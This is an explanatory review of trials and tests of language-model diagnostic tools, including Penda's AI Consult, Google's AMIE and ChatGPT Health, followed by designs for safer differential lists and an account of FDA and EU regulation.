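Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs in the background of the electronic record. Whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the history or the diagnosis, the software sends the text entered so far to GPT-4o and shows the result as a coloured signal rather than a ranked list. Green means no concern, and yellow means there is advice that the clinician can choose to open. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but may then ignore. An earlier version worked only when clinicians pressed a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits.

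In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians at 15 clinics access to the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups over 39,849 visits (its group counts add up to 39,579). A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, read the notes from 5,666 of these visits. They rated each part of the care from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

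| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The figures for diagnosis imply an error rate of about 35% without the tool and 29% with it. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa 0.23 for diagnosis), but the ratings were blind, so their disagreement is unlikely to have created a false difference between the two rates.

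A bigger problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. If a clinician listens to a child's chest but doesn't write it down, the visit looks worse on paper than it was. Some of the apparent improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore come from better record-keeping. OpenAI also funded the study, and several of its employees were among the researchers.

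The colours were informative but unreliable. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last check of the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green, so a clinician who took green as confirmation would have been wrong about one time in five.

### Getting clinicians to use it

In the first month, Penda trained clinicians to use AI Consult but did little to encourage them to act on it. These clinicians left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits. The rate was about the same for clinicians without the tool, for whom the software recorded warnings but didn't show them.

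Penda then appointed an experienced user at each clinic to help colleagues, coached clinicians individually and showed them how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with others'. This rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. In the first month, the tool had reduced diagnostic errors by 6%, which could have been chance, and treatment errors by 4%. In the following seven weeks, it reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%.

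Korom and colleagues credit this active rollout for much of the tool's effect. That is plausible, but during the first month Penda also made the software faster and removed unhelpful warnings, and the clinicians were gaining experience. A fair test of the coaching would have required giving it to only some of the clinicians who had the tool.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the warnings. The share of visits in which at least one type of check was red at first fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% without it. Visits were longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

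### The randomised trial

None of this shows that the AI improved patients' health. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, and 3.8% of those in the AI group weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a separate randomised trial whose main outcome was patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Researchers phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and independent Kenyan family physicians decided whose treatment had failed. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and suffering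 harm, for example from a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The adjustment changed the direction of the result because the two groups weren't spread evenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the control group's. If treatment fails more often at clinics that supplied a larger share of the AI group than of the control group, the raw percentages make the tool look worse than it is. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, though each was very uncertain.

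Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Five fewer would still be about a quarter of all failures, a worthwhile reduction for a tool that costs four US cents per patient. They planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter.

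The experts' ratings were more favourable. They reviewed notes from 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and documentation higher in the AI group. The University of Birmingham used this finding as its headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, but the experts were again judging care from notes that the tool had helped shape.

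The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. It considered 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision was justified in only 28% of cases, so it must have objected to many of the partial responses too. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial had no added incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason better advice didn't clearly lead to better health.

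### Reported cases

Individual cases can show how a tool helps or fails, but not how often. In a report by Michigan Public (2026), Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, describes hearing a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She says she would have missed the problem on any other day, and she credits AI Consult with catching it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment.

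Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the 2025 rollout, seven about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the other group. Two of the patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, whose clinician didn't have AI Consult. The software had recorded several red warnings that the heart and lungs needed a closer check, but it didn't show them to the clinician. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have AI Consult. It had recommended oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing, but early in the rollout the warnings didn't always appear on screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

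Korom and colleagues judged that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had seen and followed the warnings. But around 40% of visits without the tool ended with an unresolved red warning, so the presence of one before a death is weak evidence that following it would have saved the patient. The content of the warnings is better evidence, because both described the danger the patient was in.

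In three other cases, the tool didn't suggest a safer alternative when a clinician made a mistake. One clinician wrongly diagnosed a child with a peptic ulcer, another prescribed an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy, and a third missed a positive test for a stomach infection. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had created a new risk. These incidents involved advice that was missing or not followed, and none involved a confident wrong diagnosis from the model that delayed care. However, staff can report only the harm they notice, and a wrong diagnosis that both clinician and model accept may never be reported.

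### AMIE, from actors to patients

AI Consult comments on a clinician's decisions, while Google's AMIE interviews patients directly. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE in text chats with trained actors playing 159 patients. Twenty primary care physicians also chatted with the same actors, who didn't know whether they were writing to a doctor or to AMIE.

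AMIE's differentials were more accurate than the physicians' at every list length from one to ten. The physicians listed only 5.4 diagnoses on average, which put them at a disadvantage on the longer lists but can't explain why AMIE's first diagnosis was right more often. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

The researchers then gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' chats. Its diagnoses were about as accurate as those from its own chats, so its advantage came from interpreting the answers, not from asking better questions. Doctors rarely diagnose by text chat, though, and Tu and colleagues warn that the test doesn't represent normal practice. Only ten scenarios involved patients with no worrying new diagnosis, too few to show how often AMIE would alarm healthy people.

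Google later extended these tests with actors. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, specialists judged AMIE's management reasoning over several visits to be no worse than that of 21 primary care physicians. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) describes a version that talks to patients by video. Evaluators rated it as highly as physicians overall and more highly for guiding the actors through a physical examination.

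The first study with real patients took place at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an appointment for a new complaint. This version of AMIE used Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models, with instructions for medical interviews but no extra medical training. At the end of the chat, it listed possible diagnoses for patients to discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

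A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and had to stop it if the patient seemed in danger of harming themselves or others, became very distressed or asked to stop, or if the conversation might lead to clinical harm. None of the 100 chats met any of these conditions. The physicians stepped in three times with remarks to patients, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as still to come.

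Zero stops in 100 chats is encouraging but doesn't rule out a meaningful risk. If 3% of chats needed stopping, a study of this size would still have none about one time in twenty. Clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE would recognise an emergency. It also excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. The patients knew that a doctor was watching. Two of the three remarks concerned possible emergencies, in which an unsupervised chatbot would have had no backup.

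### How good were AMIE's lists?

Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98 for the analysis. Eight weeks after each visit, three internists read the patient's record and decided on the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis or something very close in 88 cases (90%). The diagnosis was in the top three in 73 cases (75%) and first in 55 (56%).

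For 52 of the patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis. The diagnosis often came from the doctor who saw the patient, who had already received AMIE's list. If the list influenced the doctor, AMIE would be scored partly against its own suggestions. AMIE's accuracy was high in both groups. It was somewhat higher for these patients than for the 46 with a confirming test, but the difference could be due to chance.

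Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's differentials about as highly as the doctors', but preferred the doctors' plans on cost and practicality. The doctors had an advantage because they could examine the patient, look up old records and read AMIE's interview. But the researchers shortened the longer list in each pair so that its length wouldn't reveal its source. This usually removed the end of AMIE's list, where an unlikely but dangerous disease would normally be. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how well AMIE covers must-not-miss diagnoses.

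The researchers measured AMIE's confidence by using another model to extract probabilities from its working after each message. Confidence rose during the conversation whether or not the final list was correct, and higher confidence wasn't associated with higher accuracy. In the successful conversations, the right diagnosis tended to appear very early. In the others, more questions didn't help, which the researchers compare to premature closure, though some of those illnesses may have been impossible to identify from a conversation.

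The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether talking to AMIE improved anyone's care. In 44 survey responses from doctors who had been able to read the transcript, 75% called it helpful, and 57% said it had probably or definitely changed what they did. As of August 2026, Google and the virtual care company Included Health were running a larger, randomised study across the US. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) promise a comparison with standard practice but don't name a health outcome. Microsoft's planned study of MAI-DxO in emergency patients will compare assessments rather than outcomes.

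### People who consult a chatbot alone

In all of these clinics, a professional made the final decision. Many people ask a chatbot about their symptoms at home, where they have to decide for themselves what to tell it and what to believe. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK.

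Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that had influenced their choice. Doctors had already agreed on the right action and listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

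Participants who used a chatbot chose the right action no more often than the control group, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, and was also more likely to name conditions from a list of serious "red flags", which are close to must-not-miss diagnoses.

The models did much better when they received the whole scenario directly. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

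| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

Some of the information never reached the model. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss. Part of the loss also occurred because the model didn't ask about the missing symptoms, as a doctor normally would.

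The models also sometimes made poor use of the information they were given. Two participants used very similar words to describe symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. A model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The loss was even larger after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, because around half of the participants then left it out of their answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of them were relevant. Participants listed 1.3, of which 39% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. A doctor can rule out conditions on a differential by examining the patient or ordering a test, which someone at home usually can't do.

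Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated users, played by a language model. The simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted how real people would do with a given model and scenario. Scores on medical exam questions barely predicted this. The gap between simulated and real users is a reason to be careful with benchmarks such as KlinikeBench, in which a model questions a simulated patient.

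According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers concluded that current models aren't ready for direct patient care. They tested three models from 2024, and users may get better questions from newer ones. The participants also weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or take a warning more seriously. But greater medical knowledge alone wouldn't fix the problem, since the 2024 models could already name a relevant condition about 95% of the time.

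### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published a test of the tool's advice on how urgently to seek care. The school's announcement, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), calls the test the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health.

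The researchers wrote 60 scenarios covering 21 areas of medicine. TechBriefly (2026) reports that three physicians decided how urgent each one was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. Each scenario had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and gender, the social situation, and barriers to care like a lack of insurance, producing 960 responses in total.

ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of responses to emergencies and too urgent in 65% of responses to non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It did well on the cases in between. Making the tool more cautious would therefore reduce the first kind of error but increase the second.

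Ramaswamy told Digital Health (*ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*) that ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions well, but did poorly when the danger wasn't immediately obvious. It advised patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, or with impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, when they should have gone to an emergency department.

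Medical Economics adds that the tool sometimes identified the warning signs in its explanations even when it advised waiting. Tests of the patient triage tools PLT and rPLT showed the same gap between identifying a danger and acting on it. NDTV (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health's crisis alerts for people with suicidal thoughts were also inconsistent.

Isaac Kohane, quoted in TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* (2026), said that language models are "least safe at the clinical extremes". The results support this for ChatGPT Health in early 2026, but the 52% rate is uncertain because each scenario counts 16 times, so a few emergencies that the tool consistently misjudged could have raised it a lot. The scenarios were also written in advance, so the rate could be higher or lower in conversations with real patients. OpenAI has released stronger models since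 then, so the rate may no longer apply.

### Patient outcomes and expert ratings

Only the two Penda studies compared health outcomes between patients whose clinicians had a language model and patients whose clinicians didn't. Neither found a significant difference.

| Study | Patients' health | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Recovery after eight days, by phone | Physicians' ratings of the notes |
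| Agweyu and colleagues | Treatment failure within 14 days | Experts' ratings of notes and warnings |
| Tu and colleagues | None (actors) | Accuracy; ratings by specialists and actors |
| AMIE in the Boston clinic | No comparison group | Safety stops, accuracy, ratings by physicians and patients |
| Bean and colleagues | None (imagined illness) | Participants' choices and the conditions they named |
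| ChatGPT Health test | None (written scenarios) | Agreement with physicians on urgency |

Health outcomes are hard to study in primary care because serious harm is rare. In the randomised trial at Penda, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group were hospitalised or died. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Two weeks is also too short to reveal the harm from a missed cancer or other slow-developing disease.

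Asking patients how they feel is easier, but it can be misleading. In the rollout study, 12.3% of patients who had received only appropriate drugs later sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who had received inappropriate drugs, such as antibiotics they didn't need. Patients may have been more satisfied when they got the medicine they expected, so a tool that prevents needless prescriptions could improve care and still lower patients' ratings.

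## How can a ranked list be made safer?

Suppose a model reads the chest pain patient's record and counts the fast pulse and unequal arm pressures twice, once from the vitals table and once from the doctor's note. It shows only its top three diagnoses:

1. Aortic dissection (91%)
2. Acute coronary syndrome (3%)
3. Muscular pain (3%)

The doctor would order the right scan, a CT of the aorta. But the list makes dissection look almost certain and doesn't show how much depends on one set of measurements. It also omits pulmonary embolism, so if the aorta is intact, the doctor has no reminder to look for a clot in the lungs, which a scan timed to show the aorta can miss.

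A safer version keeps all five diseases in order of likelihood and gives ranges: dissection 21–62%, muscular pain 18–37%, acute coronary syndrome 9–19%, reflux 7–14% and embolism 4–9%. Beside this ranking is a must-not-miss list:

| Must not miss | Findings for and against | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Aortic dissection | Sudden pain through to the back, unequal arm pressures | CT of the aorta now |
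| Acute coronary syndrome | Chest pain, but first troponin normal | Heart tracing now, second troponin at three hours |
| Pulmonary embolism | Fast pulse; nobody has examined the legs | Examine the legs; decide whether the CT should also cover the lung arteries |

The list ends with two short lines. The first gives the missing information: a repeat blood pressure measurement in both arms, an ECG, a second troponin and a leg examination. The second gives the finding that would change the order. If the repeat pressures are equal in both arms, muscular pain becomes the most likely diagnosis, though the scan is still needed to rule out dissection.

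### The reasons for each change

Counting the pulse and arm pressures only once lowers the probability of dissection from 91% to 52% and raises that of embolism from 1.6% to 5.4%, above the 2% threshold for testing. Software can help by labelling each finding with its time and observer and merging duplicates before the model reads them. Similar grouping worked for GPT-5.5 on clinical trial reports, but not for two smaller models.

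A separate must-not-miss list protects diseases that a likelihood ranking puts near the bottom or cuts off. Doctors can write the list in advance for each main complaint, so that a disease such as embolism is considered even if the model omits it. The model then has to give a reason for keeping or removing each disease. The best evidence for this separation comes from CaRDI, which omitted severe diseases much more often when researchers removed its separate probabilities for the alternatives, although the patients were simulated. The list also needs the test threshold to keep it short, or patients with chest pain will get too many scans.

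Showing which evidence is missing helps prevent premature closure, because a doctor can't tell from a ranked list alone whether a test was normal or never done. SuffiCE training made a model's confidence respond somewhat better to missing evidence, but a program can also simply check the record against a list of expected results. Showing which finding would change the order gives the doctor something specific to check and reveals when the ranking depends on one doubtful measurement.

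The ranges in the example come from recalculating the probabilities for both possible results of the repeat arm measurement. Embolism stays above 2% either way, so the doctor can see that the decision to consider it doesn't depend on that measurement. The ranges cover only this one source of uncertainty and would be wider if they included doubts about the likelihoods. Asking a model the same question many times isn't a good substitute, because its answers can agree closely and still be wrong, as GPT-4's were in the urinary infection case. A stated range also needs testing. If a model gives 4–9% for embolism in many patients, between 4% and 9% of those patients should have one.

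Most of these changes are plausible but untested on the people who would use them.

| Change | Failure it addresses | Tested on users? |
|---|---|---|
| Merging copied findings | False confidence | No, only on models |
| Separate must-not-miss list | Omission of a dangerous disease | Only indirectly, through AI Consult's coloured warnings |
| Missing data and the deciding finding | Premature closure | No |
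| Ranges instead of bare ranks | Reading first place as near certainty | No |
| Findings for and against | Following a wrong diagnosis | Partly: radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4's answers were also better in that format |

### Handing the case to a person

Another safeguard is deferral, in which the software withholds its answer and sends the case to a clinician when its confidence is below a limit. The right limit depends on the cost of a mistake. If a review costs *R*, an accepted error costs *E* and the reviewer always finds the error, accepting a diagnosis with probability *p* of being right is worthwhile when:

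(1 − *p*) × *E* < *R*, or *p* > 1 − *R*/*E*

If an error counts ten times as much as a review, the limit is 90%. A limit of 60% makes sense only if an error counts no more than 2.5 times as much.

Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, tested a 60% confidence limit on hospital notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi. A small language model trained for the task sorted each note into one of six broad categories, such as "spinal", "hip" or "unknown". The software deferred a note for review if the model's confidence was below 60%, if the symptoms didn't support the category according to a resource checked by physicians, or if the text had language problems such as mixed scripts. The researchers chose the limit using separate validation data, to balance accuracy against the number of reviews.

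| 5,000 notes | Accepted | Deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 3,615 (72.3%) | 1,385 (27.7%) |
| Correct | about 3,051 | about 524 |
| Wrong | about 564 | about 861 |

Accuracy was 84.4% on the notes the rule accepted, compared with 71.5% on all 5,000. Of the answers it deferred, 62% were wrong. But about 564 of the accepted answers were also wrong, and clinicians would have had to review more than a quarter of the notes. A policy that relied mainly on confidence reached 80.2% accuracy while accepting 75% of the notes. Ali and colleagues configured the policies separately, so the difference in accuracy doesn't show how much the other two checks added.

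The size of the benefit is hard to trust because the same model was 87.9% accurate on the full test set without deferring any notes, which is better than its accuracy on the accepted notes. The 5,000 notes were a random sample of that test set. Chance can't explain a gap of 16 percentage points in a sample this large, and the paper doesn't explain it either. The test was also retrospective, and no clinicians reviewed the deferred notes. The researchers assumed that reviewers would catch 70% of errors, and so estimated that they would correct about 603.

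Requiring a minimum probability for the leading diagnosis also doesn't prevent omissions. With the leading diagnosis at 52%, the chest pain patient's case would go to a doctor. But if the arm pressures were counted twice, the software would accept dissection at 91% and leave out embolism. A safer rule would also send a case to a doctor whenever the software can't rule out a disease on the must-not-miss list, though in an emergency department this might apply to most patients.

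### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of diagnoses and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. The developer chooses that probability, say 95%, and needs a group of past patients with known diagnoses whom the model hasn't seen in training. For each of these *n* calibration patients, the developer calculates a score:

*s* = 1 − (probability the model gave to the true disease)

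A high score means that the model gave the true disease a low probability. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (*n* + 1) × 0.95, rounded up, as the cut-off *q*. For a new patient, the set contains every disease to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

With 99 calibration patients, the cut-off is the 95th score. If that score is 0.92, the set includes every disease with a probability of 8% or more. For the chest pain patient, the set contains dissection, muscular pain, acute coronary syndrome and reflux.

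If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration patients, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will need larger sets. It fails if the new patients differ from the calibration patients, for example because the hospital has opened a stroke unit, or if the supplier has changed the model.

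However, the set for the chest pain patient leaves out embolism. The method permits this because its guarantee is an average over all patients. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a dissection and the target is 95% coverage, which allows 50 misses. If the sets omit dissection for all 20 but include the correct diagnosis for the other 980, coverage is 98%, which exceeds the target.

### A guarantee for each disease

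The remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each dangerous disease, using only calibration patients who had that disease. Statisticians call this class-conditional conformal prediction. The guarantee then applies to each dangerous disease separately, so on average at least 95% of patients with a dissection will have it in their set.

This guarantee requires many more cases. A 95% target requires at least 19 patients with a dissection. With only 18, the formula requires the 19th score, which doesn't exist, so the only way to keep the guarantee is to list dissection for everyone. A 99% target requires at least 99 cases.

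Even 19 dissections are a weak basis for the cut-off, which is then the lowest probability of dissection that the model gave any of those 19 patients. One unusual or wrongly recorded patient can determine it. The 95% is also an average over possible calibration groups, and with 19 cases there is a 14% chance that the true coverage is below 90%. With 199 cases, that chance is under 1%. If 2% of patients have a dissection, finding 199 cases takes about 10,000 patients.

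Beth Israel Deaconess's emergency database could supply enough cases of several dangerous diseases. But it records only the dissections that doctors found, so the guarantee would not cover the kind they tend to miss. Pooling dissections with heart attacks would provide more cases, but the far more numerous heart attacks could again hide the missed dissections.

The per-disease guarantee also does not limit false alarms. If the model gave one of the 19 dissections a probability of only 0.3%, the set would include dissection for every patient whose predicted probability of dissection was at least 0.3%. A doctor would still need the test threshold to decide whom to scan.

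### What US law exempts

In the US, some of these design choices affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded certain decision support software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device. The FDA explains how it interprets this exemption in its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It published the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January, replacing a version from September 2022.

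Software is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, such as symptoms and test results, or with other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't rely mainly on the software.

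A ranked list of possible diagnoses can meet all four. The 2022 guidance required a list of options. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports critics' objection that this forced developers to invent choices where guidelines pointed to one answer. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate. Its examples include a differential based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, which may contain only one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

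That example closely matches the software in this field, but it uses the wrong test for dangerous diseases. An embolism with a probability of 1.6% might count as highly improbable, but whether a doctor should ignore it depends on the harm of missing it. An overconfident model will also rate the alternatives as improbable too often.

Time-critical advice fails the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to review its basis. The FDA also says that automation bias increases when action is urgent and can cause errors of both omission and commission. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document by the consultancy Innolitics, includes the agency's examples of software that remains a device. They include alarms for stroke or sepsis, and a program that uses reports of heart tracings and cardiac enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack.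 A list for chest pain in an emergency department would therefore probably be a device, while a similar list for months of joint pain might be exempt. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't defined "time critical", so the boundary is unclear.

The FDA's rules give developers who want to avoid regulation a reason to leave out urgent warnings and trend analysis, even though both make the list safer. An urgent warning about dissection makes the list look more like an alarm, which the FDA regulates. A single set of vital signs is ordinary medical information, but hourly pulse and oxygen readings count as a pattern, so software that analyses them to detect a deteriorating patient is a device.

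For software that claims the exemption, the FDA recommends showing which inputs the recommendation used and which were missing, corrupted or unexpected. It also recommends a plain description of the method, the data behind it and the validation results, so that doctors can judge whether the results apply to their patients. Developers who build on another company's general-purpose model may struggle to describe the data, since they often don't know what the model was trained on. The model's own written explanation can't replace this description, because it can sound convincing without showing how the model reached its ranking.

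Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers doesn't qualify for the exemption. The FDA applies its existing device policies to this software, and under those policies it chooses not to enforce some requirements for products it considers low-risk.

The agency is also considering an approach designed for generative AI, and in a discussion paper announced on 18 August it asked for views on assessing risk, testing before release and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The proposal would grade devices by how independently they act and how serious their decisions are, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*. Developers would first test a device on benchmarks and then confirm its competence in clinical use, loosely following the way doctors train. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*),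 so the January document still applies. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### European rules

The European Union has no equivalent exemption for software whose basis a doctor can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally at least a class IIa device. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before sale. That assessment doesn't guarantee better diagnoses, as the trial of Prof. Valmed showed. Some older products that meet certain conditions have until the end of 2028 to comply. Whether the rules apply depends on the purpose for which the developer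 sells the software, so a general chatbot may fall outside them even if doctors use it to diagnose patients.

The AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of requirements for high-risk AI. This category includes AI medical devices that a notified body must assess, which covers most diagnostic software. Developers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs, state how accurate the system is and monitor it after sale. They must also design it so that a person can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias.

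The Act as passed applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and in December it proposed leaving most of the detail to the device rules instead. Developers should check which amendments are in force before relying on either date.

### Monitoring after release

A list that was safe when a hospital bought it can become unsafe if the supplier updates the underlying model, doctors change how they write notes, or a new disease appears. Any of these changes can invalidate a confidence limit or a conformal cut-off without producing an error message. According to Katten, the FDA's discussion paper therefore raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying general-purpose model as well as the product built on it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance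 of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the agency had already asked in September 2025 how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and what should trigger a reassessment.

For must-not-miss diseases, a hospital can compare the number of cases the model predicted with the number that occurred. In the earlier calibration example, the model predicted one embolism in 100 patients and five occurred. If its estimates were right, five or more would occur in about one in 300 such groups. The estimates are therefore probably too low, and the hospital should recalibrate the model or withdraw it.

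The comparison works only if the hospital follows up patients who went home as well as those it scanned. Counting reported incidents isn't enough, because staff can't report a missed embolism that nobody suspected. The hospital also needs to track false alarms and how often doctors override the software, since a warning that doctors routinely dismiss gives little protection.

### Lighter or stricter control

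The argument for lighter control is that delay also harms patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, warned in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly designed rules could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also objected to abrupt category lines, arguing that developers will design around them instead of reducing the risk. The January guidance already contains such lines. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event can escape enforcement, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours is a regulated device.

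The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wants regulators to count both the harm of sending patients to hospital needlessly and the harm of failing to send them. This is reasonable, because ChatGPT Health often made both mistakes. The Chamber's request that regulators not presume patient-facing tools to be riskier is harder to accept. Chatbots didn't help people choose the right action in the UK experiment with imagined illnesses, and a patient at home has no doctor to catch the model's mistakes.

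On the other side, groups representing hospitals and doctors want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). These groups have an interest in avoiding liability, but their argument is sound for anything a hospital can't inspect, such as training data or an unannounced model update. Hospitals can more easily find out what happened to their own patients, so they must keep some of the responsibility. The AMA, the largest association of US doctors, calls for oversight proportional to risk, which both sides could accept in principle.

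The US exemption is based on the assumption that a doctor who can review the reasons for a recommendation will catch its errors. The trial of CORA casts doubt on this, because doctors often gave up correct answers even though the program showed its sources. This is a good reason to regulate lists more strictly when doctors use them in emergencies, where they have even less time to check. Lighter regulation is easier to justify for second opinions on illnesses that progress slowly, especially in clinics with few doctors. In both settings, regulators could require developers to publish how often the software misses each dangerous disease and how many false alarms it raises.
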